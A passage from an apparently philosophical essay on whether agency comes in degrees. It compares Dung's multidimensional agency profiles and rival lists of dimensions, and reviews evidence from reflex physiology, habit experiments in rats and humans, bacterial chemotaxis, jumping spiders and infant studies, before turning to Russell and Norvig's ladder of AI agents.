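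DiFrisco and Gawne's charge is most damaging to the view that agency competes with mechanisms as an explanation, and a single scale doesn't require that view. Babcock and McShea, for instance, describe the beetle's brain in detail and regard their account as compatible with such descriptions. But a single scale still needs its own evidence. If agency were one quantity, an animal's rank on one measure should help predict its rank on the others. Animals with more levels of internal control should also be easier to train and better at carrying out plans in unfamiliar conditions. Biologists could check this across many species. The beetle under its shield is already one case where the rankings differ.

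## The view that agency has several dimensions

On the profile view, agency has several dimensions, and a creature can gain on one while losing on another. For example, a shield over a dung beetle's head raises the beetle's agency on Babcock and McShea's measure and probably lowers it on Dennett's. Both measures may be right if they track different dimensions, whereas on the single-scale view at least one must be measuring the wrong thing.

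The philosopher Leonard Dung gives the fullest version of this view in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025). Dung thinks a single threshold explains too little. A theory that allows no degrees, and counts either only human beings or nearly all animals and AI systems as agents, cannot describe how a bacterium differs from a cat, or a cat from a chess program. A single scale can describe some of these differences, but Dung rejects its assumption that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. He also thinks people use the idea of agency for too many purposes for any one quantity to serve them all.

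### Dung's five dimensions

Dung treats each system as a point in a space with five dimensions. Its position in that space is its agency profile.

| Dimension | What it covers | Minimal case | What a high score takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | A bacterium that avoids harmful substances; a chess program | Choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes |
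| Autonomy | Functioning without anyone's intervention | Any animal, since it starts moving by itself | Learning about the world and gaining goals that nobody built in |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Any animal; a robot that pursues goals | Success in the physical world with no human assistance or monitoring |
| Planning | Making decisions that build on one another towards a goal | A scrub jay, which can learn to value one thing as a means to another | Coherent plans over long periods |
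| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | A human being, and perhaps some intelligent animals | Reflecting on reasons, and endorsing or rejecting them |

For the first dimension, Dung uses Dennett's test of whether it helps to treat a thing as having goals. A table doesn't move, and a pocket calculator doesn't seek out or maintain any state, so neither has goals.

A system has more efficacy when another being, usually a person, has to do less for it to affect its surroundings. A program that only gives someone information to act on has none, and a system that acts while a person supervises and corrects it has a little. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lack efficacy and so have diminished agency, although they are agents and score high on the other dimensions. He doesn't say this of people with paralysed legs, who have many other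 ways of affecting their surroundings.

Intentionality comes closest to what Davidson and Korsgaard meant by agency. Patrick Butlin has argued that some AI systems already act for reasons, because they represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be. Dung replies that the first dimension already covers this ability, and he describes intentionality as something more demanding. The system has beliefs that it can combine and revise in the light of evidence, and it can consider its reasons as reasons. Dung holds that these abilities together are enough for acting for reasons, but he leaves open whether a system could do so with less. He does not require consciousness for any of the five dimensions, partly because disputes about who is conscious would then become disputes about who is an agent.

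### Which profiles can be ranked

Someone who says a cat has more agency than a chess program may be thinking of one dimension, such as autonomy. On Dung's account, the statement taken literally is true if the cat scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The table applies this rule to four invented systems, with scores from 0 to 3.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
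|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

B has more agency than A, and D has more than both A and C. The rule does not rank A against C, B against C, or B against D, because in each pair one system scores higher on autonomy and efficacy and the other scores higher on every other dimension.

Two systems are not equal just because they cannot be ranked. If C were equal to both A and B, A and B would be equal to each other, but B is ahead of A on four dimensions.

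Adding up the scores would rank every pair, and D would rank above B by 9 to 7. But if autonomy and efficacy counted three times as much as the other dimensions, B would rank above D by 15 to 13. Dung offers no weights, and it is hard to see what could justify any particular set. Choosing weights would in effect turn the profile back into a single scale.

The rule leaves most pairs unranked if the dimensions vary independently. With no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems scores higher on all five dimensions would be one in 16, and with eight dimensions it would be one in 128. Animals that plan well also tend to learn well, so real scores are probably related, and more pairs could be ranked in practice.

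Even so, the rule, read literally, implies that a person with locked-in syndrome does not have more agency than a bacterium. She lacks efficacy, while Dung holds that bacteria have a minimal degree of it, since they move and affect things without human help. Dung could answer that the person is far ahead on the other four dimensions and that no overall comparison is needed. But most people would say that she has more agency overall. Efficacy may not belong among the dimensions, because it depends partly on a system's circumstances. A program's efficacy goes up when someone connects it to a robot arm, although the program itself stays the same.

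Dung notes that his account has a similar rationale to the proposal by Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) that animal consciousness has several dimensions. On a view like theirs, too, one species may be more conscious than another in one respect and less conscious in a different one, with no answer to which is more conscious overall.

### The minimum

Dung keeps a threshold for agency. He imagines a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random. It needs no help to start moving or to knock over a chair, so in one sense it behaves autonomously and efficaciously. But Dung argues that real independence from others requires independently pursuing goals of one's own. He therefore holds that a system with no goals scores zero on all the other dimensions too, so something is an agent if and only if it has some minimal goal-directedness.

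On this account, any amount of goal-directedness makes something an agent, just as any amount of moisture makes something wet. But Dung still has to decide whether a thermostat is an agent. His reason for excluding the pocket calculator doesn't apply, because a thermostat maintains a state. He could say that attributing a goal to a thermostat adds too little to count, but then he would need to say how much is enough.

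He could also accept the thermostat as an agent with a very low profile. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton take this approach to slightly more capable systems in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner is an agent, provided that people keep its limits in mind. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and checks the floor for dust. Chai and Railton contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which may move in a similar pattern but does not use anything it detects to accomplish a task.

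Describing agency with a profile of several dimensions, instead of a single scale, makes cases like the vacuum cleaner easier to accept. Calling a vacuum cleaner a slight agent suggests that it has a little of whatever a person has. A profile can show that it learns to some extent but does not reflect on reasons at all.

But a profile, like a place on a single scale, doesn't classify movements. The woman reading the newspaper has the same profile while her tongue moves and while her pupils narrow.

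### Hyman's four dimensions of human action

John Hyman, in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), uses "dimension" in a different sense, which applies more directly to things people do. He holds that human agency has four dimensions, each with its own concepts, and that the traditional idea of a will confused them:

- The physical dimension concerns agents, their powers and what they cause.
- The psychological dimension concerns desires, aims and intentions.
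- The ethical dimension concerns choice and whether someone acts voluntarily.
- The intellectual dimension concerns reasons, knowledge and belief.

In his review of the book for the online law journal Jotwell, Dennis Patterson explains the point through the law of duress. In an English perjury case, Lord Widgery said that duress is a defence if threats of death or serious injury have so overborne a person's will that committing the offence was no longer her voluntary act. Widgery's critics reply that a threatened witness can still refuse, however unwise that would be, so her choice to lie is voluntary. Hyman agrees that she can normally resist, but denies that this makes her lie voluntary. For him, voluntariness is an ethical matter that depends on how grave the threat was and on the value of what she sacrificed by giving in. She can therefore lie intentionally without lying voluntarily.

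The same separation helps with the tongue. The reader moves it, which is a physical matter, but she doesn't intend to, which is a psychological one. Asking only whether the movement is an action conflates the two. Hyman does not restrict action to creatures with intentions, and he mentions spiders and people who murmur in their sleep. In his review of Hyman's *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, Buckareff (2016) objects that something in a spider might play the role of an intention even if the spider doesn't represent it as one. He also doubts that murmuring in one's sleep is an action. The tongue is a better example, since the reader is awake and can stop moving it.

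As Buckareff describes Hyman's account, an action is a use of an agent's causal powers to bring about change, and anything whose parts have different functions can be an agent. By that standard, the narrowing of a person's pupil seems to be an action. If it is not something the person does, Hyman needs a further idea, such as guidance by the whole creature, to explain why.

Hyman's dimensions are also not scales. A system can be high on planning and low on efficacy, but a lie told under threat is not high on the psychological dimension and low on the ethical one in the same way. His account supports the idea that "Is this an action?" may combine several questions, but it doesn't show that any of them has an answer that comes in degrees.

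### Choosing the dimensions

Other authors who accept the profile view have chosen different dimensions:

- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), keep autonomy and efficacy but replace the rest of Dung's list with goal complexity and generality.
- Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy.
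- Barnaby Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gathered properties that philosophers, biologists, social scientists, psychologists and AI researchers connect with agency. He reduced them to eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (thinking about one's own goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence.

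The choice of dimensions depends partly on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system might seek power would check whether it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world, considers long and varied plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about effects far away and far in the future, works as a unit towards the plan it judges best, and adapts that plan when circumstances change. Each of these six traits comes in degrees, and a system could have some without the others. A question-answering program might make elaborate plans for finding an answer but be indifferent to what happens afterwards.

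Crook shows that the choice of dimensions also depends on what the list is for. People tend to recognise agents by visible features, such as a body and movement that starts by itself. What makes an agent hard to deal with can be less visible, such as how fast it learns and how flexibly it pursues its goals. A list made to explain why people see something as an agent would therefore differ from a list made to warn them about it.

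Which systems can be ranked also depends on which dimensions are on the list. By Dung's rule, D has more agency than A. If embodiment is added and A scores 3 on it while D scores 0, the pair can no longer be ranked. Adding a dimension never makes an unranked pair rankable, because the scores that conflicted before still conflict. So anyone who dislikes a ranking can remove it by proposing another dimension on which the lower system scores higher, and a defender of the ranking has to explain why the new dimension is not part of agency.

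Dung defends his list as useful, including for explanation, and says this defence can be read in two ways. On the metaphysical reading, the account describes what agency is, and its usefulness is evidence that it is true. On the pragmatic reading, the account is a good tool for comparing humans, animals and machines, and it need not match any independent fact about agency. He stays neutral between the two.

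The rival lists are a problem for the metaphysical reading, because if different lists are useful for different purposes, the usefulness of one is weak evidence that agency really has those dimensions and no others. The pragmatic reading avoids this problem, since people can use several lists as they use road maps and geological maps of the same country. But it leaves open whether agency itself comes in degrees, because on that reading degrees are only part of one helpful way of describing agents.

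### Are the dimensions separate, and what unites them?

Apart from goal-directedness, Dung's dimensions are supposed to be conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any of the other four and low on the rest. This fits some cases, such as a person with locked-in syndrome, who can plan and reflect without efficacy, or a program that might plan well but do nothing until someone types a request.

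However, the dimensions overlap. Requiring an operator to approve each of a robot's movements lowers both its autonomy and its efficacy. Learning counts toward two dimensions, because Dung requires it for high autonomy and for even minimal planning. This doesn't undermine his ranking rule, because counting an advantage twice never turns it into a disadvantage. But the overlap would distort a total score across the dimensions.

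A more serious problem arises if one of Dung's dimensions combines two, since he assumes that each is unified. Suppose one program runs day and night by fixed rules, and another has learned almost everything it does but waits for a request. Dung ranks the first as more autonomous, because on his account learning adds to autonomy only in a system that can already start by itself. It would be at least as natural to say that the first is more self-starting and the second more self-taught. Dung's objection to a single scale of agency therefore applies to some of his own dimensions. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly objects that numbered levels of autonomy, such as those for self-driving cars, suggest a single spectrum where there are several.

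If the dimensions can be separated so freely, we need a reason to count them all as dimensions of agency. Dung answers that the four besides goal-directedness describe how a system pursues its goals: by itself, with real effects, over long periods, and for reasons that it owns. This explains why the list includes planning but not weight. But speed, persistence and skill at working with others also describe how a system pursues its goals, so Dung's answer doesn't explain why the list has only these five dimensions.

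Chai and Railton unify their capacities differently, as a connected "functional kind", meaning that the capacities together let a system accomplish tasks that need all of them. They define some capacities in terms of others. Expectation combines representation with goals, learning corrects expectations, and autonomy is the ability to exercise the other six without outside control. This better explains why the capacities belong together, but it makes the profile view less distinctive, since a system cannot gain expectation before it has representation and goals. The more closely the capacities are connected, the more the possible profiles fall into an order, and the more the view resembles Tomasello's sequence of kinds.

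If evidence showed that animals' scores on the different dimensions rise and fall together, a single scale would describe animals well enough, even if other combinations are conceivable. Dung says that his first three dimensions are less useful for animals, because all animals have them at least minimally. He thinks they are more useful for artificial systems, which can have one without another.

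### Intentionality and the old threshold

Dung writes that someone is an intentional agent "if and only if one is able to act for reasons". This wording sets a threshold close to Davidson's. In Dung's account the threshold no longer separates agents from everything else, but it still seems to apply within the fifth dimension, where it separates systems that score zero from those that score above zero.

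One response is to grade intentionality too, and Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) have proposed a test that does this for AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the test gives separate scores for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. On purpose, a system that merely reacts and represents no goal scores 0, and one that sustains self-directed agency across different contexts scores 4. But the results map onto levels that serve as thresholds for managing risk, so the test still relies on thresholds when somebody has to make a decision. And a system that scores well on purpose and coherence might still lack the ability Korsgaard cared about, which is to recognize a reason as a reason.

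The transformative picture of reason is harder to fit into this view. Comparing profiles requires a score for planning to mean the same thing for a scrub jay as for the graduate who takes a job. If Boyle is right that reason changes a creature's other capacities, the graduate's planning differs in kind from the jay's, and the two don't belong on one axis. Dung can reply that tests of how far ahead a creature acts apply to both. This shows that the comparison is possible for some purposes, but not that it captures what matters about human planning, which a follower of Boyle would say includes being answerable for one's plans.

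Other critics want a line between agents and non-agents for practical reasons. Symons and Abumusab, in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, recommend studying the dimensions and degrees of agency without taking adult humans as the model. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that the human model is too narrow but argue that having some agent-like qualities is different in kind from being an agent. They point out that people change their behaviour around agents. For example, the owner of a cat that likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there. They add that people rely on machines but trust only agents, and that treating a machine as an agent like us would mean giving it responsibilities.

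This is a good reason to want clear answers, but people can need a yes or no about something that varies by degree, as when they set a voting age. Dung's account also already includes a threshold, but it is too low for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's purpose, because bacteria meet it and people don't entrust tasks to bacteria.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that an agent's behavior reflect what it has learned and experienced as an individual. They exclude single-celled organisms because these seem to respond as their kind does, whatever has happened to them. This requirement is close to what Dung calls high autonomy. Davidson's threshold is close to the lower end of Dung's intentionality, and the threshold that Barandiaran and colleagues set for living things is near Dung's minimum. All of them could accept the same profile for a spider and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they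 disagree about which dimension matters most, and a profile does not include that information.

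## Evidence from reflexes, habits and simple animals

If agency begins at a threshold, one might expect a change in how movement is controlled somewhere between a reflex, such as the narrowing of the pupil, and a deliberate choice, such as a graduate's choice of a job. Physiologists and psychologists have run many experiments on the cases in between, mostly for other purposes. A sharp break in their results would not prove the threshold view, because there might be agency on both sides of the break. A smooth increase would not refute it, because several distinct mechanisms can together produce a smooth curve.

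### Whether "reflex" and "voluntary" name two classes

The physiologist Georgiy Procháska gave the first formal definition of a reflex in 1784. He thought that the soul used the nervous system to produce actions, and that the nervous system could also produce movements without the soul, which implied a sharp line between the two. That line lost its basis in the early nineteenth century, when Charles Bell and François Magendie discovered that some nerve roots of the spinal cord carry sensation and others carry commands to the muscles. Physiologists then came to see the whole nervous system as turning input into output. In 1863 Ivan Sechenov argued that everything people do is a chain of reflexes. In 1884 the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson arranged movements along a continuum from the most automatic to the least.

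At a workshop in 1998, five researchers on the control of movement tried and failed to agree on definitions of "reflex" and "voluntary". *What do reflex and voluntary mean?* (Prochazka, Clarac and colleagues, 2000) sets out their five positions. Arthur Prochazka had suggested scoring each movement on a list of features. On his list, voluntary movements are ones that people can suppress, are conscious of and start by themselves, and they tend to be unpredictable, complex and learnt. Reflexes have the opposite features. One colleague called the scheme "a classic example of bad pseudo-science", and the weights given to the features would have been arbitrary. But even a blink or a knee jerk would score some points as voluntary, because people can feel these movements and influence them a little. Unhurried hand movements would score some points as reflexes, because people often make them without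 attention.

A gradualist will welcome this, but it fits several dimensions better than one scale, because the features can occur separately. In alien limb syndrome, which sometimes follows a stroke, a patient's arm may reach out and grasp things without warning. The movements are complex and the patient is aware of them, but she cannot control them and may sit on her hand to keep it still. The reader, by contrast, can stop the idle movement of the tongue but hasn't noticed it. Dung's profiles describe whole beings, whereas a list like Prochazka's could describe single movements.

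The other physiologists wanted fewer criteria. For John Rothwell, a movement is voluntary to the extent that the person can interrupt it, whether or not she is paying attention to it. This criterion counts tongue movements as voluntary and resembles Frankfurt's idea of readiness to intervene. The ability to interrupt a movement also comes in degrees. People with Tourette's syndrome, for example, can hold back a tic for a short time, until the urge becomes too strong.

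Jonathan Wolpaw distinguished movements by the stimuli that explain them. A tap on the knee makes the kick predictable, while how a person greets an old acquaintance depends on years of earlier meetings and on the person's mood. Wolpaw put all behaviour on a continuum between these extremes, and he expected the class of reflexes to grow as neuroscience explained more. As an account of agency, this oddly implies that a person's choice would move towards the reflexes once scientists could trace its causes, even if nothing about the person had changed.

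Gerald Loeb proposed defining a reflex as a triggered response that nobody can voluntarily modify while it is under way. Walking is not a reflex by this test, because it is slow enough for the walker to adjust it midway. Loeb's proposal offers the best hope of a sharp line, because experimenters can measure how long a voluntary correction takes.

### The stretched arm

In 1956 the physiologist P. H. Hammond published an experiment on what he called an apparently involuntary response of the muscles. In experiments of this kind, a participant holds her elbow at a fixed angle against a steady pull. The experimenter tells her either to resist or to let go when the pull changes, then suddenly stretches the muscle. Electrodes record a series of bursts of activity in the muscle. The times in the table come from the review *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal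 pathways*.

| Time after the stretch | Response | Effect of the instruction in the classic experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 20–45 milliseconds | Short-latency, through the spinal cord alone | Little or none |
| 50–100 milliseconds | Long-latency, through the spinal cord and the brain | Much weaker if the person is to let go |
| From about 100 milliseconds | Voluntary | Absent if the person is to let go |

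Physiologists usually count everything above the last row as involuntary because, according to *Interactions between stretch and startle reflexes produce task-appropriate rapid postural reactions*, the fastest voluntary response to a similar stimulus begins after 90 to 100 milliseconds.

A threshold theorist can say that the person acts when she gets ready to resist. On this view, the burst at 60 milliseconds results from that act, as an alarm clock's ringing results from setting it the night before. Nothing she decides after the stretch can reach the muscle in time to affect that burst. A gradualist will point out that a reflex is supposed to depend little or not at all on a creature's aims, and that each burst depends on them more than the one before.

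Newer experiments make the top row of the table less clear-cut. In *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025) analysed data from 16 people holding the handle of a robot. One of two targets lit up, and between 250 and 500 milliseconds later the robot jerked the hand towards the target or away from it. The researchers compared each muscle's response when reaching the target would stretch it with its response when reaching the target would shorten it. The long-latency response already depended on the target after 250 milliseconds of preparation. The short-latency response did too, after 300 milliseconds in a muscle at the back of the shoulder and 350 in a chest muscle.

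So a person's aim can affect even a response that runs through the spinal cord alone, if she has had time to prepare. The minimum preparation time may only be the point at which the effect became large enough to detect, rather than a real threshold. The short-latency response is small and hard to separate from noise, and a significant result at 300 milliseconds does not show that there was no effect at 250.

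Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou (2026), in *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex*, reanalysed two earlier experiments with 16 participants each and recordings from seven muscles. The short-latency response, the earliest part of the reflex, depended mainly on the load the arm was already carrying and the direction in which it was jerked. The task influenced the response most between 75 and 100 milliseconds after the jerk. They averaged the participants' data before fitting their model, so the analysis does not show how much individuals differ.

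Besides timing, the response to a stretch can depend on the task and on whether the muscle is already working. In *Effects of Perturbation Velocity, Direction, Background Muscle Activation, and Task Instruction* (Weinman, Arfa-Fatollahkhani and colleagues, 2021), a robot bent the wrists of 13 people 240 times each. The participants had to yield or to keep up whatever effort they were already making. In a muscle along the back of the forearm, the long-latency response was larger when they kept up the effort, but only if the robot stretched the muscle while it was already working.

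These results count against the idea that every movement either depends fully on the person's aims or does not depend on them at all. They don't show that the underlying control varies smoothly, because the long-latency response combines the activity of several pathways, and electrodes on the skin record only the total. The instruction might affect each pathway either fully or not at all, and the total could still rise by degrees.

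Attention raises the same difficulty. In Buehler's example of the macaque, one system serves the animal's search and another reacts to conspicuous objects, and a threshold theorist can cite this division. But a gradualist can point out that both systems assign priorities to places on a single map of the scene, and that attention goes to the place with the highest priority.

### The frog without a brain

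A spinal frog is one in which an experimenter has cut the spinal cord off from the brain. If something irritates its skin, the frog wipes the spot with a hind leg. In *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex* (1980), the physiologists Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman put an irritant on a foreleg and moved the foreleg to different positions. The hind leg adjusted its wiping to match. The same group later found that the frog uses several equally effective paths to wipe a given spot.

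This is more flexible than most people expect of a reflex. Eduard Pflüger, who studied such animals in the nineteenth century, concluded that the spinal cord had a psychic power and perhaps even consciousness. A present-day gradualist can give the cord a modest place on the scale without going that far. A threshold theorist who requires control by the whole creature will answer that the cord, not the frog, does the wiping. Prochazka and colleagues report that animals in this state rarely start to move unless something stimulates them, which supports this answer.

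The threshold theorist still needs a reason to deny that the spinal cord is all that remains of this animal's control over its legs, and the experiment cannot provide one. The experiment also doesn't show that the wiping depends on any aim, because a fixed rule that turns the position of the foreleg into a movement of the hind leg would have the same result. To find out whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome, experimenters have to change how much it wants that outcome.

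### Actions that outlive their point

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this with rats in *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981). Their test is now standard, and it has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while pellets of another kind arrive whatever it does.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats one of the two kinds and then receives an injection that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike that kind.
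3. The lever returns, but pressing it no longer produces any food, and the experimenters count the presses.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the other kind. Both groups had been ill, so illness does not explain the difference. Because no pellets arrived in the last step, the rats could not have learned then that pressing led to something they disliked. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets.

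Psychologists call control goal-directed when an animal chooses an action by the present value of its expected outcome, and habitual when it chooses by the stored value of the action itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a rat's lever presses produce a pellet and that a pellet is worth 4 to it. Under goal-directed control, a press is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the rat then falls ill away from the lever and a pellet's value drops to −4, a press is worth −2 and the rat should stop. Under habitual control, past rewards have given the press a stored value of 2, which the illness does not change, so the rat keeps pressing until enough presses have gone unrewarded.

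Adams reported in 1982 that training can shift rats from goal-directed to habitual control. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine then found that the two kinds of control depend on different parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Heavily trained rats with damage to the outer part pressed less when the food lost its value, while rats with damage to the inner part kept pressing even after much less training.

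This is the best evidence of a break in these experiments, because it identifies two mechanisms that can work without each other. But most of the results are group averages, which leave it unclear whether the change within a rat is abrupt. If a press were worth the average of its two values, which is 0 in the example, every rat might press at a middling rate. The group average might be the same if half of the rats were wholly goal-directed and half wholly habitual. The effect of training also depends on the set-up. Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats that pressed two levers for two different foods remained goal-directed even after long training.

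In people, the shift has been hard to produce. Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported it in 2009. Their participants pressed buttons to earn snacks, on one day or over three days, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training did not make people more habitual. Two were attempts to repeat the 2009 result, two used tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant, and one tested whether people slipped into responses that were no longer rewarded. A joint preregistered study by four laboratories, which Eva Pool and colleagues published in 2022, also found no overall effect of training.

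These failures don't show that people have no habits. A few days of pressing buttons is little practice compared with a driver's years of changing gear, and people in a laboratory may watch themselves more closely than drivers do. The test also infers a habit when behaviour doesn't change, which can have other causes. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) avoided that weakness. They trained people to press a particular key for each symbol and then changed which keys were correct. When people had very little time to respond, those with long practice often pressed the old key. With slightly more time they pressed the new one, so the old habit was there, but people usually had time to override it.

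The break between goal-directed and habitual control in rats' brains, if there is one, most plausibly separates two ways of acting. If a threshold theorist required goal-directed control for agency, a rat that had earned its five-hundredth pellet would no longer be acting when it pressed the lever, although it still walks up to the lever and presses it. A driver's practised gear change would not be an action either, if it had become habitual. Hardly any threshold views have to accept this consequence, since Davidson's test and Frankfurt's both count the gear change as an action.

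A gradualist could describe habit as a lower degree of agency, since a habitual movement responds to fewer facts about its outcome. That fits the results in rats, but the failures in human studies support neither a gradual shift from one kind of control to the other with practice nor an abrupt switch.

### A bacterium and a hunting spider

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* drifts towards food even though it cannot steer. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells under a microscope and found that each cell swims in a fairly straight run for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. When a run happens to lead towards more food, the cell swims for longer before it tumbles. Later experiments showed that the cell compares the food concentration over the past second or so with the concentration over the few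 seconds before.

A gradualist can find a little of several capacities here, including memory and sensitivity to whether conditions are improving. Barandiaran and colleagues can add that the swimming helps keep the cell alive. Steward can reply, as she does about the paramecium, that a simple rule explains the cell's whole path.

The random tumbles also bear on her requirement that an agent settle matters that nothing settled beforehand. If the direction after a tumble is truly random, nothing earlier settled it, but neither did the bacterium. An undetermined movement is therefore not enough for agency, and her account depends on the idea that the creature itself settles how it moves.

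Julius Adler reported in 1969 that bacteria unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. This is roughly like the test with the rats, because the sugar was worthless to these cells. The comparison is inexact because Adler's mutants never had any use for galactose, whereas the rats lost their liking for the pellets, and because bacteria also have sensors that respond to their own energy supply. Still, the result suggests that at least some of the swimming depends on the chemical itself and not on its benefit to the cell. This counts against describing the bacterium as seeking nourishment in the way a goal-directed rat does, but not against a view on which agency requires only self-maintenance in normal conditions.

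The jumping spider *Portia* behaves very differently. *Lecture 12* of the *Mind and Reality* notes describes an experiment that Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross reviewed in 2011. Each spider began on top of a central pole, from which it could see a lure (a dead spider fixed to a cork disc) on one of two ramps, chosen at random. The gap was too wide to jump, so the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, then climb one of two other poles and follow the path from it. It sometimes had to walk past the wrong pole or start by walking directly away from the lure. None of the spiders had seen or used such paths before, yet they chose the right pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

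The spider must therefore have kept some information from looking at the scene that guided it after the lure was out of sight. This might be a plan of the route, or something simpler, such as a bearing towards a pole that the spider fixed on while its eyes followed the path back from the lure. The choice of pole alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. Other behaviour of *Portia* is even weaker evidence of planning. It approaches spitting spiders from behind but goes straight towards a female carrying eggs in her mouth, who can't spit until she drops them. An inherited rule for each kind of prey would produce the same behaviour.

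If the detour involves a plan, it adds to the doubt about Frankfurt's premise that spiders have no intentions. It is also a problem for Tomasello, who thinks that the ability to imagine possible actions came with early mammals and that lizards lack it. Agency could still have evolved in steps, but his steps would not match the order in which he places living animals.

The finding doesn't favour the single-scale view over the threshold view either. *Portia* probably has more of one ability than its close relatives, but a threshold theorist can place both above the threshold.

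### How infants recognise an agent

Experiments on infants are evidence about the concept of agency, not about agency itself. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed one-year-olds a computer animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. They then removed the obstacle. In one test display the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

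The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the more familiar movement and an infant who had noticed only the path should have found the straight approach more surprising. Infants in a comparison group, for whom the obstacle had never been in the way, showed no such preference, so the jump was not simply more interesting to watch. Gergely and Gergely Csibra concluded that infants expect a thing with a goal to take an efficient route to it. Infants can expect this without crediting the thing with beliefs. This is one of the studies behind Steward's claim that the concept of an agent is simpler than the concept of belief.

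She also cites a study in which seven-month-olds watched one object stop short of another, which then moved off. They looked longer at this than at a collision, as if surprised that one thing could move another without touching it. They showed no such surprise when the study used people instead of objects.

In 1998 experiments by Amanda Woodward, the main critic Steward mentions, infants saw a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys swapped places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it reached for the same toy in its new place, but not when a rod replaced the hand. This suggests that infants first learn about goals from familiar human actions and do not apply the idea to everything that moves efficiently. Woodward's findings may be compatible with Gergely's, since his infants were older and his circle gave them other signs of a goal.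 Steward replies that her own argument doesn't depend on who is right, because both sides agree that the idea of a goal-directed agent comes months before the idea of belief.

That seems right, and it weakens Davidson's claim that people can't make sense of an agent without beliefs. But the concept's early appearance doesn't show which things it correctly applies to. Infants apply it to a circle on a screen, and adults who watch the same animation get an impression of purpose even though they know there is none. The fact that the concept sorts things into agents and non-agents also doesn't show that agency has a sharp boundary. People see distinct bands of colour in a rainbow, although the wavelength of the light changes smoothly.

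The cues that infants use can also come to apply to different things without any change in the concept. Steward cites psychologists who thought that children come to treat robots as a separate category, partly because the robots of the 1990s coped badly with obstacles. A robot that finds its way round a chair gives an infant much the same sign of a goal as Gergely's circle did.

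## How AI systems behave when they neither react by rote nor deliberate

The engineers of a robot that steers round a chair can inspect how it chooses its path. In older AI systems, this is enough to tell what kind of process is behind a movement, because a programmer wrote the process. It is not enough in systems that learn most of what they do.

### The textbook ladder

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, uses the word "agent" loosely. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, quote its definition, on which anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors is an agent. The textbook then ranks agents by how they choose what to do:

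- A simple reflex agent follows rules that link what it senses now to what it does. A vacuum cleaner of this kind sucks when the floor under it is dirty and otherwise moves on.
- A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it can't sense at the moment, such as which corners it has already cleaned, and its rules can refer to them.
- A goal-based agent has a description of some state to bring about and works out which actions lead there, as a route planner does.
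- A utility-based agent puts a value on each outcome, so it can trade a faster route against a cheaper one.

The two simpler kinds of AI agent are both called "reflex" agents, but the word fits loosely for a vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been. It responds to its past as well as to the dirt, though it still has no goal. The two more complex kinds come closer to deliberation, because they compare possible actions before performing one. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* describes the ideal version, which works out the probability and value of each outcome of each action. Real systems have limited time and computing power, so they have to cut the calculation short.

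At each level, a programmer could point to the part of the program that holds the rules, the record or the goal. Nobody writes those parts for a system that learns, so people have to find out after training what kind of process it produced.

### Learning with and without a map

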